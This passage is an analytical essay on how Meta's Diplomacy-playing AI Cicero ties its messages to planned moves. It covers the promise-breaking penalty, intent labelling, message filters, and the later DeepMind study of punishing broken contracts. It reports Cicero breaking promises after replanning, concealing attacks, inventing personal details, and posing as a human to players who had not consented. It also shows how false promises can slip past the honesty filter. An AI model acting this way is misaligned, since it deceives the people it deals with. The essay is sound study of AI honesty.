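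Researchers have since used human anchors in other settings. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) applies a similar penalty in simulated driving, using an anchor policy trained on data from human drivers. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) reports that agents trained with little or no such penalty drifted much further from human strategies than agents trained with a stronger one.

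Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) used piKL to produce training examples for DipLLM, a language model that learned to choose orders directly, one unit at a time. It outperformed Cicero in Diplomacy games without messages while needing only 1.5% as much training data. However, DipLLM is harder to control, because Cicero's developers could change its behaviour by editing a scoring rule, whereas the results of that rule are built into DipLLM's weights.

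### The price of a broken promise

Once Cicero has its predictions for the other players, it chooses its own orders by a simple rule:

choose the action *a* with the largest *u*(*a*) + *λ* ln *τ*(*a*), with *λ* = 0.003.

The first term is the expected value of the action against the predicted moves of the other players. In the second, *τ*(*a*) is the probability that a person in Cicero's position would choose the action after the same conversations. A probability below 1 has a negative logarithm, so this term is a penalty that grows as the action becomes less likely. It is the same penalty as in piKL, because the divergence from the anchor policy is −ln *τ*(*a*) for a player who chooses one action with certainty.

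Suppose that Cicero is France and has promised to support an English move into Belgium, but could march to Munich instead. After the promise, the anchor policy might give the supporting move a probability of 0.6 and the march to Munich 0.01. (These two figures are illustrative.) The promise is then worth

0.003 × (ln 0.6 − ln 0.01) = 0.003 × ln 60 ≈ 0.012.

Cicero will break its promise and move to Munich if doing so raises its expected score by more than 0.012. The seven players' scores add up to 1, so the average score is about 0.143 and the threshold is about 9% of that.

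That penalty is small compared with what a player can gain by capturing a supply centre. In Cicero's games, unless somebody won outright, each player's share of the points was proportional to the square of the number of centres they held. Suppose that France holds six centres, four other players hold five each and the remaining two hold four each. If the game ended there, France would score 36/168, or 0.214. If France first took one centre from a player with five, it would score 49/172, or 0.285. The gain of 0.071 is almost six times the penalty for breaking the promise. In the middle of a game the gain is less certain, because another player may retake the centre, but a betrayal that secured one would often be worth the penalty.

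The penalty also rises slowly as an action becomes less probable, because it depends on the logarithm of the probability. If the march to Munich had a probability of one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the penalty for breaking the promise would be 0.026. An action that improbable might not make the shortlist of 35.

The developers could have increased the penalty for breaking a promise by raising *λ*. At 0.3, the top of the range used for predicting other players, the penalty for breaking the promise to England would be 1.2, more than all the points in the game, so Cicero would always keep it. But Cicero would then also copy people's ordinary mistakes, and it would be easier to trick, because *τ* depends on what other players write as well as on what Cicero has promised. With a high *λ*, Russia's false thanks for the convoy to Belgium would have had a real influence on Cicero's choice of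 move.

Bakhtin and colleagues chose a smaller *λ* for Cicero's own move than they mostly used to predict other players' moves, so that Cicero could depart from typical human play when that play was weak. They report that even a *λ* of 0.003 made Cicero favor the action most consistent with its dialogue when several actions had similar values. Diplodocus, which had no dialogue, used 0.0001 for most of the game. On the first turn, Cicero's developers multiplied the anchor strengths by 10 to get a more human variety of openings. If they also did this to the strength for Cicero's own move, a promise like the one to England would have been worth about 0.12 on that turn.

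The published rule penalises an action according to how surprising it would be coming from a person, and has no term for deception. Breaking a promise is often surprising, since people in Diplomacy keep many of their promises and a promise makes the matching move more likely. But if most people would break their word in some position, *τ* will be higher for the betrayal, and the rule will favour it. The rule also penalises an unusual move that breaks no promise and that Cicero has announced to nobody. Any protection Cicero has against sending false messages comes mainly from other parts of the system, which tie each message to a planned move and filter the resulting messages.

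### Replanning after each message

Cicero recomputes its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest version. It sent and received an average of 292 messages per game. The games had at most 16 turns with negotiation, so its plan could change about 18 times per turn.

A promise can therefore be sincere when Cicero makes it and false by the time the players reveal their orders. Suppose Cicero is playing France, and that supporting England in Belgium is worth 0.200 and marching to Munich is worth 0.190. Cicero plans to support England and promises to do so. Germany then says its army is about to leave Munich. The planner changes its prediction for Germany, and the value of marching to Munich rises to 0.215. Switching would gain 0.015, more than the 0.012 that the promise is worth, so Cicero changes its plan. If the value had risen only to 0.210,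 the gain would have been 0.010 and Cicero would have kept its promise.

The promise has some influence on the new plan because the anchor policy predicts Cicero's own move from the conversation, which now includes the promise. This raises the probability of the supporting move and the penalty for choosing any other. But the planner does not require Cicero to tell England about the change. Any further message to England will reflect the new plan, but if Cicero sends none, England will issue its orders based on the old one. Critics and developers disagree about whether to call such a reversal a lie or a change of mind.

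The online league's five-minute turns made the timing even looser. Cicero took 10 to 30 seconds to produce a message, and other players often wrote faster than that, so it might never have managed to reply if every incoming message had restarted the process. The developers therefore ran each of the six conversations on its own machine and restarted the process there only when the player in that conversation wrote something. As a result, Cicero could send England a message based on a plan it had made before hearing from Germany. To save time, Cicero also reused its plan for several outgoing messages when nothing new had come in. Even a message that matched its plan could therefore be slightly out of date when Cicero sent it.

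## How Cicero's messages are tied to its planned moves

Cicero's honesty comes from a link between its plans and its messages. The language model writes messages to fit the planned move, and filters then discard some of those that fit badly. The published system has no component that labels an option deceptive and deletes it, although Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* reported that the developers had intentionally removed its ability to lie.

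In December 2022, when the team answered questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, Noam Brown, one of the developers, wrote that the language model had learned to produce messages that honestly match the moves it receives, and that Cicero "always inputs the action it actually intends to take". Programming determines which action the model receives, but whether the message matches that action depends on how well the model learned, and therefore on the data it learned from.

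### From a plan to a message

Suppose again that Cicero is France and is about to write to England. The planner has picked the orders it would submit if the turn ended now, including support for an English move into Belgium. It passes only these orders to the language model, not the alternatives it considered. According to *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), the developers did this to keep Cicero's messages consistent with its actions. A language model that received several possible moves could promise one while Cicero played another.

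Diplomacy players often use messages to ask for something, so the language model also needs a move for England. Cicero chooses this move using the planner's forecast of what England will do and an "imitation intent model", which predicts the moves a person in Cicero's position would be likely to talk about next. A move qualifies if each of these predictions gives it at least a tenth of the probability of that prediction's most likely move. Cicero picks the qualifying move that is worth most to Cicero, assuming it carries out its own plan. If no move qualifies, Cicero uses the imitation model's most likely move.

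The figures below are invented to show the rule at work.

| England's move | Planner's forecast | Imitation model | Value to France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter Belgium | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.200 |
| Stay in the North Sea | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.188 |
| Enter Belgium and pull a fleet out of the Channel | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.212 |
| Enter Belgium and send every other unit against Russia | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.230 |

A move needs at least 0.05 in the first column of probabilities and 0.06 in the second. The last move would suit France best, but England is unlikely to make it and people would seldom propose it. Cicero picks the third, and its message may ask England to take Belgium and clear the Channel. England's half of the plan is only a suggestion, so a message can misstate Cicero's plans only through France's half.

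The intent consists of the two moves and a short forecast of both players' later moves. Bakhtin and colleagues define a message's intent as the most likely set of actions that the sender and recipient will take, now and over several future turns, if neither says anything more. The language model, which has 2.7 billion parameters, receives the intent as text, along with the board, recent orders and Cicero's conversations with the six other players. It also receives a rating for the sender, which the developers always set to the top fifth of players so that Cicero would imitate strong players. Because the model samples its words at random, the same intent can produce many different messages.

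Bakhtin and colleagues show the effect with one opening position and several plans for England. When the plan was to take Norway and move aggressively into the Barents Sea, against Russia, the model's message to Germany described both moves. Its message to Russia contained only a question about whether an English army in Norway would be a problem. Both messages fit the plan, but the one to Russia left out the Barents Sea move, which Russia most needed to know about.

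Cicero's plan exists as a list of orders before it writes a message, so researchers can compare the two afterwards. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) used Cicero's intents as the record of its plans, but they had to ask the human players to enter theirs by hand.

### Labelling the training messages

Records of human games contain the messages people sent and the orders they finally submitted, but not what each player was planning when writing a given message. To train a model that writes messages based on plans, the developers had to attach an intent to each of about 12.9 million messages.

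The orders that the two players later submitted are an obvious but imperfect label. They can differ from the content of the message if the sender was lying or changed plans later in the conversation.

Labelling lies with the orders their senders submitted would have taught the model to lie. If players who went on to attack Munich had sent Germany 1,000 messages about it, and 300 of those messages promised to stay away, the model would learn to make that promise in 30% of the messages it writes about Munich when the plan is to attack. Cicero would then often make the same false promise, even when the planner gave the language model its true plan.

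The developers therefore trained another model to work out the orders that a message implied. It predicted the players' orders from the board and the conversation. To make the prediction depend more on the message in question, the developers cut off everything after it and added a line from each player reading "I've entered those orders", as though the two had just agreed. To predict the recipient's orders, they also removed the recipient's other conversations.

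In one illustration, England offers to have its North Sea fleet support Belgium. That message is labeled with France's army staying in Belgium with English support. France answers that the army is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support it there. England's second message is labeled with support for the move to Holland, although both messages belong to the same turn and England submitted only one set of orders.

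This labelling model also learned from human games, so it could have learned that promises often precede betrayals. To reduce this risk, the developers left out the turns in which people seemed most likely to have lied. They computed a "lie score" for each turn by estimating how likely it was that somebody would complain at the start of the next one. If *M* is a list of complaints such as "you lied to me last turn", the score is

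lie score = the maximum, over all pairs of players *i* and *j*, of the sum over *m* in *M* of *P*(*i* sends *m* to *j*).

The probabilities came from a language model that received the turn's conversation and the position that followed, but no intents. The developers removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores and called the rest the "truthful" subset.

The score measures grounds for complaint, which is not quite the same as lying. A lie that the victim would never notice scores low, while a sincere promise that the sender later abandoned can score as high as a lie. Removing such promises still makes sense here, because the labelling model needs examples in which words and orders agree. The developers chose the 5% cut-off, and it does not estimate how often people lie in Diplomacy.

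Only the labelling model was trained without these turns. The dialogue model, which writes Cicero's messages, was trained on nearly all of the messages, including the lies. If a player falsely promised to stay out of Munich, the message was paired with a label for a plan to stay out. The dialogue model therefore learned from a human lie as if it were an honest message from a player with a different plan.

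The developers tested the labels on 194 messages whose orders they had written out by hand. They counted how often the predicted orders included the ones in the message.

| Labelling model | Match |
|---|---|
| Basic version | 77% |
| Started from a model already trained on Diplomacy dialogue | 87% |
| With the added lines of agreement | 93% |
| Trained on the truthful subset | 97% |

Each row adds one change to the row above. Removing the suspected lies accounts for the last four percentage points, or about eight messages. Most of the improvement came from the other two changes, and with so few messages the contribution of the truthful subset is uncertain.

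Cicero's honesty therefore depends partly on its training data, even though it plans and writes separately. The planner guarantees that the language model receives the true plan, but not that the model's messages will reflect it. If the labelling model had often attached hostile plans to friendly promises, Cicero would have written friendly promises when it planned to attack, and no developer could have found the fault by reading the planner's rules.

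The labels are also less informative for vague messages. A sentence such as "let's keep working together" names no orders, so the labelling model has to guess them from the board and the earlier conversation. The dialogue model then learns that such sentences go with many different plans, so it can produce them whatever Cicero is about to do.

### How closely unfiltered messages followed the plan

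Two expert Diplomacy players on the team picked 126 interesting situations from human games and rated the messages that models wrote for each situation. They knew that a model had written every message but not which model. A language model given only the conversation contradicted the plan in 30 situations. Adding the board and recent orders lowered this to 21, and also adding the intent lowered it to 9, or about 7%.

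Giving the model the plan as well as the position removed more than half of the contradictions that remained when it had only the position. It also raised the share of messages that the experts judged to be of notably high quality from 29% to 37%, and fewer messages conflicted with the position on the board.

Jonathan Gratch, who studies negotiating programs at the University of Southern California, was less impressed. In USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022), he points out that experts rated about 10% of messages as inconsistent with the plan or the game, which he said suggested that Cicero was "saying a lot of crap". But the ratings measure how well the language model followed its instructions before Cicero filtered its messages, and the positions the experts chose were not typical.

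### Discarding messages that contradict the plan

The intent-correspondence filter tests whether a message makes Cicero's own planned move look less likely. It uses a model that predicts a player's orders from the conversation. Let *a* be the move that Cicero plans for the current turn, *D* the conversation so far and *u* a candidate message. The filter computes

change = *P*(*a* given *D* and *u*) − *P*(*a* given *D*)

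and discards *u* if the change is below −0.005, a fall of half a percentage point. (The developers describe the comparison in words, and this is the most natural way to write it.)

Suppose Cicero, playing France, plans to move to Munich, and the model gives this move a probability of 0.30. If promising to support England in Belgium instead lowered that probability to 0.05, a drop of 0.25, the filter would discard the promise. A remark about the value of the alliance would pass if it lowered the probability to 0.297, a drop of 0.003, but the filter would discard the same remark if it lowered the probability to 0.29.

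The threshold is so sensitive that it catches many harmless messages. The developers set it using 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of Cicero played against people. Annotators had found that 20 of these messages did not match Cicero's intent. The filter caught 13 of the 20 (65%) but also discarded 24% of the other messages, so nearly everything it discarded had matched the plan. In Cicero's league games, the filter discarded 18.78% of the messages that the language model generated.

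The 65% recall was measured on only 20 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 41% to 85%. The figure may also be too high, because the developers chose the threshold using the same messages. Across all possible thresholds, the filter's measure ranked a mismatched message as worse than a matching one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

These figures suggest roughly how many contradictions got through. About 762 of the 1,013 messages would have passed the filter, and seven of those were mismatched, which lowers the rate from 2% to 0.9%. Cicero sent 5,277 messages in its 40 league games, so at that rate it would have sent about one message per game that contradicted its plan. Starting instead from the 7% that the experts found in positions they chose, the rate after filtering would be about 3%, or four to five messages per game. The final version may have done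 better than either estimate, since other filters also removed some contradictions.

One of Cicero's message filters was a set of 16 classifiers trained to tell human messages from corrupted or badly written ones. The set was meant to block nonsense, but twelve of the classifiers received the intent as part of their input, so they could also flag a message that named the wrong province. Such an error about Cicero's own plans can look much like a lie. The set as a whole rejected 53% of messages in the league games.

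An expert player also reviewed how the correspondence filter performed in five games between copies of Cicero. Most of the discarded messages did not clearly contradict the plan, though many were poor or, in the expert's phrase, "generic waffle". The review found no case of the filter blocking a contradiction that would have helped Cicero. So these mismatches looked to the developers like mistakes, which the filter was meant to correct. Jonathan Gray, another member of the team, told the Reddit audience that the filter removed "the most egregious cases".

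If the planned move already has a probability below 0.005, the filter passes every message, because none can lower that probability by 0.005. Many reasonable actions have low probabilities because an action covers all of a player's units. Betrayals are especially likely to be among them, since an earlier promise has already made them improbable. In the previous section's example, the march to Munich had a probability of 0.01 after France promised to support England. If France repeated the promise and the probability fell to 0.006, the change would be only −0.004, too small for the filter to block the message. The filter is therefore more likely to catch the first false promise than the second.

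### Discarding messages that cost too much

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that giving the language model Cicero's real move maximises honesty but can reveal a planned attack to its victim. The value-based filter reduces this risk.

The language model writes eight candidate messages. For each one, Cicero again predicts the recipient's orders, this time as if it had sent the message, using the same planning method as before. It then calculates the expected value of its own planned move against those orders. The predicted orders can depend on the message but not on Cicero's plan, because the recipient would not know the plan.

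Cicero applies the filter only when the choice of message matters enough, which means that the scores of the best and worst of the eight messages differ by at least 0.007 of the game's points (about 5% of an average player's score) or by a factor of at least 1.1. The developers set these limits so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time. When it applies, Cicero discards the three lowest-scoring messages and sends one of the others at random.

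Experts compared messages the filter had discarded with ones it had accepted in 127 scenarios. When they had a preference, they chose the accepted message 62% of the time, which is somewhat better than chance. Because they were judging which message was better to send, the test cannot show whether the filter affected Cicero's honesty.

Part of Cicero's design keeps it from overestimating what its messages can achieve. A message can raise Cicero's score only by changing what the recipient is likely to do, and the planner assumes that recipients act in their own interests. If Cicero offers Germany something too good to be true, or asks it to make an obviously bad move, the planner predicts that Germany will not go along, so the message gains little.

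### Honesty and concealment

According to *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the first filter chooses messages that reinforce the partner's belief that Cicero will do what it intends, and the second chooses messages that influence the partner to Cicero's benefit. With an ally, the two filters usually choose the same messages. If France plans to support England in Belgium, saying so makes the support seem more likely to England and encourages England to make the move.

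With a victim they conflict. The hypothetical candidates below are messages to Germany from a France that plans to attack Munich.

| Candidate message | Value to France | Value-based filter |
|---|---|---|
| My army will stay out of Munich (false) | 0.206 | keeps |
| My army is going to Belgium (false) | 0.204 | keeps |
| What do you make of Russia's opening? | 0.201 | keeps |
| Has England written to you? | 0.200 | keeps |
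| Good luck this turn | 0.199 | keeps |
| I can't promise anything about Munich | 0.194 | discards |
| Munich looks weak to me | 0.190 | discards |
| I am attacking Munich | 0.180 | discards |

The value-based filter removes the three messages that would warn Germany. Used alone, the filter would raise the chance of sending a lie from 25% to 40%, because two of the original eight messages are false and both are among the five that remain. If the correspondence filter catches both false messages, the remaining three are unrelated to Munich.

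The two filters discard statements that contradict Cicero's plan and statements that reveal it, so the messages that remain tend to conceal it. Small talk, questions and remarks about other parts of the board pass both filters. The developers intended Cicero to be discreet, and compared its situation to rock-paper-scissors, where a player should not announce rock before playing it. Brown told Popular Science (*Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*) that the team was filtering out "the most extreme forms of deception", but that the bot would sometimes leave out information for strategic reasons, such as its plans to attack the recipient.

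This arrangement relies mostly on the correspondence filter to stop lies, because any lie the filter misses is likely to score well on a value estimate that ignores lost trust. The developers discarded the worst messages instead of always sending the best, so as not to restrict the dialogue too much, and this choice also helped limit lying. If Cicero had always sent the highest-scoring message, it would have chosen the false promise in this example whenever the correspondence filter let it through.

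The language model is also least reliable when the plan is hostile. Players seldom tell someone that they are about to attack them, and the labelling method gives their false promises a peaceful intent. The training data therefore contained few messages that announced an attack to its target. Bakhtin and colleagues report that hostile moves sometimes produced intents unlike those in the training data. A language model is more likely to make mistakes with such intents, and those mistakes may include statements that hide an attack.

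### Statements that the link does not cover

Even when everything works, Cicero's correspondence filter checks only what a message implies about Cicero's own orders for the current turn. By contrast, when Wongkamjan and colleagues asked human players to mark their own deceptive messages, the players could include broken commitments, lies about other players, hedging about alliances and anything else they felt was deceptive.

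Cicero checks its messages against its planned moves only once, before sending them, so it does not catch promises that its later replanning makes false. The essay *We need to talk about Cicero* argues that consistency this short-lived hardly counts as consistency.

The planner considers only the current turn, so the intent's moves for later turns come from the imitation intent model, which predicts what people would probably intend after such a conversation. The developers chose this method to save time and because the best move for a later turn is hard to know in advance.

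If Cicero tells England in spring that it will help take Holland in the autumn, the promise may reflect what a human player would plan. But the planner has not evaluated that move and may choose a different one when autumn comes. The correspondence filter does not check the later move either. Alliances in Diplomacy depend heavily on such promises, such as an offer of help now in return for a province next year.

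Cicero can tell England that Germany is planning to attack, or that Russia has proposed an alliance, but its intents don't include third parties' moves. The developers considered including them but decided against it because richer intents would have been harder to label in human messages, harder for the planner to choose, and more likely to confuse the language model.

The model receives all of Cicero's conversations, so it has the information to report accurately what Germany said. But it learned from players who sometimes misreported such things, and no filter compares its report with Germany's messages. The nonsense classifiers may catch a claim that makes no sense in the position, but a plausible false claim about Germany's intentions would probably get past them.

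Human players chat about their lives, earlier games and problems with the website. Cicero's language model learned to do the same and made up personal details. The developers blocked about 100 words and phrases that tended to appear in such inventions, including "timezone", "previous game" and "internet". This list stopped 10 of the 1,330 messages in an unfiltered sample.

A list of words cannot catch every false claim a system might make up. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive AI systems, reports that Cicero told another player about a girlfriend it did not have. The planner had not chosen this claim to gain an advantage. Because the claim did not contradict any planned move, the correspondence filter would not block it.

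Cicero's stated reasons for its moves have the same problem. An intent contains orders but not the planner's reasons for choosing them, so when another player asks why Cicero attacked, the language model has to make up an answer. The developers knew the model was bad at this and trained one of the nonsense classifiers on poor justifications. That classifier could reject an explanation that sounded wrong, but it had no access to the planner's actual reasons.

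Cicero can also mislead a player by saying nothing, as when it drops a promise to England without telling England. A separate model, trained on when people send messages, decides whether Cicero should write to each player. It receives the conversation and the position but not Cicero's plan, so it cannot detect that Cicero no longer plans to keep the promise.

The developers found that this model wrote too rarely, so they added two rules. In the first two years of the game, Cicero tries to send every player at least one message at the start of each turn. In any year, it also tries to write to a player if its initial plan for the turn has the two of them helping each other or attacking the same opponent. The second rule applied to at least one player on 65.5% of turns after the first two years. No similar rule prompts Cicero to write when it plans to attack the player or withdraw promised help.

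## Why the developers kept Cicero from lying

The rules of Diplomacy allow lying, so developers who want a program to win need a reason to restrict lying. Cicero's developers could have had a strategic reason, since players who lie lose allies. They could also have had an ethical one, since Cicero's opponents were people who did not know they were playing a machine, and researchers might hesitate to let the program deceive them further. The developers repeatedly gave the strategic reason. They also wrote about the ethics of the experiment, but their public statements barely connect those ethics with the limits on lying.

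### Lying as bad strategy

In the team's Reddit session, MetaAI_Official wrote that many Diplomacy players lie but the best do so very rarely, because lying destroys the trust they have built. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion who worked on the project, told Vice that Cicero performed better when it did not lie. Meta AI's *AI GAMEPLAY*, a page of demonstration videos, presents Goff's view under the heading "Using honesty as a tactic". Brown gave a similarly practical reason for filtering out the most extreme deception: "that's not helpful" (Pradeep, 2022, *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans*).

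Cicero's planner could not work out for itself whether honesty wins games, because its estimates left out most of the damage done by losing other players' trust. People who knew the game had to supply that long-term judgement. If honesty does win games, a good enough planner should be able to find this out without their help.

Goff gave no figures for the improvement, and the league games tested only a largely honest Cicero, so they cannot show how a lying version would have done. Conversation also may not have mattered much to the result. According to USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), limiting Cicero's messages in later games against people barely changed its score.

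Cicero's honesty came partly from solving an engineering problem. Bakhtin and colleagues say they based messages on planned moves so that the planner could propose moves that helped both players and the language model wouldn't have to work out which moves were legal and sensible. MetaAI_Official gave much the same explanation on Reddit. The paper also treats honesty and coordination as benefits of the same choice, since an ally can support a move only after learning what it is.

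These motives explain honesty towards allies better than honesty towards victims. When Cicero wrote to a player it was about to attack, the developers could have given the language model a decoy plan. If Cicero, playing France, planned to move to Munich, the model could have received a plan to stay in Burgundy, and its message to Germany would have been legal, coherent and false. Hostile plans sometimes produced intents unlike those in the training data, and a decoy would have eased that difficulty. Neither engineering motive rules out decoys, but the team's belief that lying destroys trust is a reason against them.

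### The ethical record

The supplement to the Cicero paper opens with a discussion of ethics that covers privacy, toxic and biased language, manipulation, and the decision not to tell players about the program. Bakhtin and colleagues do not present the limits on lying as a response to any of these concerns.

Bakhtin and colleagues warn that a program that can write messages to advance a plan may learn to nudge people towards it, and the plan may be a bad one. They contrast a plan to teach someone a new skill with a plan to defraud someone of money. In Diplomacy, they argue, the potential for manipulation extends only to plans in a board game. Before anyone deployed the technology in the real world, they wanted more research into safeguards, including ways to detect machine-written text and rules requiring bots to identify themselves in commerce and politics. Making messages match the program's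 plan would not remove the danger of manipulation, because a planner can choose a true message for its effect on the listener.

The closest thing to an ethical motive is a remark in Vice, apparently by Goff. He described the team's privacy precautions as extreme and said the team treated research ethics as "key parts of the challenge, not obstacles to success". He called privacy one of several "other, non-AI ethical considerations", which suggests he thought the AI itself raised ethical questions, but the article does not quote him on what they were.

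Brown discussed the experiment at length on the No Priors podcast, in the episode *The bot Cicero can collaborate, scheme and build trust with humans*. He explained why the team had not told the players they were playing against an AI, but gave no ethical reason for restricting lies. Some of the developers may have had such a reason privately, but there is little public evidence of it, so it would be a mistake to cite Cicero as a system that its makers kept honest out of concern for the people it played.

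### What the players knew

webDiplomacy, the website that hosted the league, told its users that it took part in AI research and that some kinds of game included AI players. But nobody told the league's players that Cicero was in their game, and they could not see one another's usernames during play.

Bakhtin and colleagues had two reasons for not telling players that Cicero was a program. They wanted to learn whether it could pass as a human, and they thought that revealing it would make a fair test of its play impossible. People talk to programs differently from the way they talk to other people, and a Diplomacy player needs others to cooperate. Players who knew a program was present would probably try to find it and then favour or shun it. In the team's earlier experiment without messages, several players said they had tried to identify the program in order to attack it, though they often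 failed.

Conversation would have given players many more clues that Cicero was a bot. Brown told No Priors that he had feared players would spot it within five games, or even two. Because the Diplomacy community is small, word would then spread, and players in later games would spend their time asking questions to expose the bot. The team hoped for perhaps 10 usable games, but Cicero completed all 40 without anyone exposing it, although Bakhtin and colleagues mention one player who voiced a suspicion about one of its accounts in a chat after a game.

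After the experiments, the team told all the participants that they had played with an AI agent, asked for their consent to publish the conversations, and offered them ways to contact the researchers. Players could therefore refuse to have their conversations published, but it was too late to decline to take part in the experiment.

There is little good evidence about how much advance notice would have changed play. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) hypothesizes that telling players about a superhuman opponent makes novices suspicious and leads experts to adapt their strategy badly. But its players were simulated, so its results are weak evidence of how people would behave.

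### Whether opponents can exploit an honest player

An opponent who knows that a player always tells the truth can ask what that player is about to do. Suppose France will attack either Munich or Kiel, and Germany can defend only one. If France picks at random and says nothing, the attack succeeds half the time. Now suppose Germany asks where France will attack. Among the players Germany might be facing, a share *q* would name the real target and the rest would name the other city.

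If *q* is above one half, Germany should defend the city that France names, and an honest France always fails. If *q* is below one half, Germany should defend the other city, and an honest France always succeeds. At exactly one half, France's answer doesn't help Germany choose. But if Germany knows that France is a truthful program, *q* is 1 for this opponent, whatever other players do.

Goff's account fits the case in which Germany is unsure. He told Vice that as Cicero became more truthful, it more often revealed its attacks to its intended victims, but still performed better. A victim who hears the true plan may suspect a lie, then a double bluff, and so learn nothing. The developers can't have thought all such leaks were harmless, since they built the value-based filter to reduce them. Goff's argument also fails when the victim knows that the speaker is a program designed to be truthful.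 Such a program could still refuse to answer, which would restore its even chance of success in this example.

According to Goff, whom Pradeep quotes, people often seek revenge during a game, but Cicero never does. This makes it a pleasant ally, but players also risk less by betraying it. In one demonstration video, a human player faced six opponents he knew were copies of Cicero. A critic argued online that the human won by exploiting Cicero's tendency to play only to win, without the other goals that people bring to a game.

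Brown replied that the team had designed Cicero for a different situation, anonymous games with a large pool of possible players, where nobody knows which player is a bot or whether there is one. People in such a game have to allow for the chance that anyone they betray will retaliate, so Cicero gets the benefit of a reputation for "tit for tat", or repaying others in kind, without having to earn it.

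He added that the planner's calculations relied on this anonymity. When Cicero predicts how other players will act, it assumes that they expect its anchor strength *λ* to fall within a range. It chooses its own moves with a single low value, which lets it depart further from human habits than they expect. If everyone knew which player was the bot, Brown said, the developers should set the planner to assume that the others know the true value. Cicero would then vary its moves more and be harder to exploit. It could still announce each randomly chosen move truthfully, but it would then lose the advantage of being unpredictable.

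Brown's reply defends the design well for the league, but it also limits what the league can show about honesty. The pool of opponents was not especially large. Across 40 games with six human players each, 82 people filled 240 places, so on average each met Cicero about three times. Because usernames were hidden, they could not apply what they had learned about Cicero when they met it again. People could do so with a program that negotiates openly as a program.

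### Punishing players who break agreements

In a study that appeared a few weeks after Cicero, Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind looked for conditions in which honesty would benefit an agent. They left their contract-breaking agents free to cheat and changed how the other players responded.

*AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) describes two kinds of contract between pairs of agents. In one, the agents promised not to attack each other on the next turn. In the other, they agreed on every order each would give. Agents that could make the detailed contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not communicate, and those limited to peace agreements won up to 56% more often. Exclusion from future deals was therefore a real penalty. One type of defensive agent refused all further contracts with anyone who had broken one, which the paper calls a mild reaction.

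The stronger defence was to retaliate. After agent *j* broke a contract with agent *i*, agent *i* stopped choosing the moves that were best for itself and chose those with the largest

*V*ᵢ − *αV*ⱼ,

where *V*ᵢ and *V*ⱼ are the two agents' estimated chances of winning. The number *α* sets how much agent *i* cares about hurting the offender. At zero it ignores the breach, and Kramár and colleagues used 1.

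In a hypothetical case, Germany has broken a contract with France, and France can make one of two moves. The first leaves France with a 0.20 chance of winning and Germany with 0.22. The second leaves France with 0.17 and Germany with 0.12. With *α* at zero, France chooses the first move. With *α* at 1, the first move scores −0.02 and the second 0.05, so France gives up 0.03 of its own chance to reduce Germany's by 0.10. France chooses the second move whenever *α* is above 0.3.

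Shunning reduced the contract-breakers' advantage, and retaliation reduced it further. When most players retaliated, contract-breakers won less often than the agents that kept their contracts. But the tuned contract-breaker that kept almost all of its contracts still won more often than the retaliating agents, by 1.7% with peace agreements and 1.0% with detailed contracts.

Retaliation is also hard to sustain because it leaves the agent that carries it out worse off, as it left France worse off by 0.03 in the example. Each agent would do better to let others retaliate. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of retaliating agents was only close to stable, because its members had some incentive to stop punishing breaches or to begin breaking contracts themselves. The researchers suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or a system for tracking reputations, might help.

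On Brown's account, Cicero benefits from people's fear of retaliation but does little to maintain that fear, because it leaves punishment to others. One such program in a league of humans probably does no harm. But if most players were such programs, players would have much less reason to keep their promises, and anonymity would prevent them from tracking reputations between games.

The two approaches also prevent different kinds of dishonesty. Cicero's correspondence filter applies even when nobody could catch the lie, but it doesn't make Cicero keep a promise after its plan changes. Retaliation gives an agent a reason to keep its promises, but only while the other players can detect a breach and are strong enough to punish it. DeepMind's agents could detect every breach of their formal contracts by looking at the next set of orders. Players would find it harder to agree on whether someone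 had broken a vague promise in English.

### Honest about moves, silent about identity

Brown told No Priors about a message he had found "kind of scary". Another player was nervous about Cicero's units near the border. Cicero was planning to move the other way, and it replied that it completely understood, that it was not planning to attack, and that the player had its word. The message was honest by the standard of the correspondence filter, but the player presumably took it as the word of a person who understood the worry and might feel bound by the promise. *AI Deception* reports that Cicero sometimes strengthened that impression by inventing details of a human life.

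There is a reasonable case for the concealment. The researchers could not otherwise have learned whether Cicero could cooperate with people who treated it as an equal. The stakes were a board game that lasted about two hours. The players had chosen to compete against anonymous opponents in a game known for deception, on a site that disclosed its involvement in AI research. The team also told them the truth afterwards.

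The first objection to having Cicero pose as a person is that the other players had not consented. A general notice on a website is not an agreement to take part in a particular experiment, and a request to publish someone's conversations comes too late to count as one. Diplomacy players accept that opponents may lie about their moves, but it is not obvious that they accept that an opponent may be a machine posing as a person. The developers therefore restricted lying about moves, which players had agreed to, but deceived them about whether their opponent was human, which they had not agreed to.

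A similar dispute arose in 2025, when researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used bots to argue with people on Reddit. The programmer Simon Willison objected that the bots had invented biographies of nonexistent people to win arguments. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but said the topic's importance to society justified the experiment. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* reports that they disclosed 34 bot accounts after the study ended. It compares the experiment with a 2014 study in which Facebook, now Meta, altered the feeds of more than 689,000 users to influence their emotions. The defence then was that the study complied with Facebook's data policy.

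Cicero's experiment was much easier to defend than the one on Reddit. The owners of the website where Cicero played cooperated with the experiment, and Cicero tried to influence moves in a board game rather than political opinions. But both teams told people about the AI only afterwards, and Meta relied partly on a general notice, as Facebook had in 2014.

The team could have asked league members beforehand whether they would accept a program in some unspecified games over the following months. Some would have refused, and others would have hunted for the bot, so the results would have been harder to interpret. Telling players which opponent was the program would have changed the experiment more. According to Brown, Cicero would then have needed a different strategy, and truthful answers about its attacks would probably have put it at a greater disadvantage.

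## How honest Cicero was in play

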